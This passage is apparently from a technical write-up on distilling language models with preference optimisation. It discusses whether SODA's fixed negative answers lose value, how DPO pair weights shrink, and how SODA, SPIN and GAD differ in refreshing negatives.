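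One epoch of training from a good starting point stays far from that extreme, and the scores suggest it doesn't harm individual answers. But SODA depends on stopping early, whereas a game with updated negatives has the target as its fixed point.

### Do old negatives lose their value?

Fixed negatives should become less useful as the student moves away from the snapshot. Once the student has stopped giving a saved answer, making that answer even less likely barely changes what it writes, and the data doesn't include any new kinds of mistake. The updates also shrink, because DPO weights each pair by σ(−d), where d is the difference inside the loss. The weight starts at ½. If training widens the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities by 50, a modest shift when spread over two 300-token answers, d reaches 5 and the weight falls below 0.01. Chen, Wang and colleagues also expect the signal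 to be strongest early in training, and they think its decline helps protect against overtraining.

Fresh negatives nevertheless made SODA worse. When the researchers replaced the saved answers with new ones at step 100, the two 3B students' LMSYS scores fell from 49.2 and 49.1 to 48.5 and 48.1. Replacing them at step 200 gave 47.8 and 47.4. They attribute the drop to the student's newer answers being closer to the teacher's, which leaves less contrast to learn from.

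In SPIN, by contrast, more epochs on the first round's negatives brought only small gains and never matched a second round with new ones. SPIN replaces the reference model along with the negatives. The description of the SODA test mentions only new pairs, so SODA may have kept its old reference model, and the mismatch with the new negatives may have hurt training. SODA may also have replaced the negatives too early. If its last stage used the same batch size of 32 as its warmup, one epoch has about 6,000 steps, and both replacements happened in the first 4%. The student would still have been close to its warmed-up state, so the test would mainly compare negatives from before and after the warmup, not fresh negatives with stale ones.

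*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* improved on GAD by combining old and new negatives. SPIN also combined them from the second round on, training on the previous round's answers together with the new ones.
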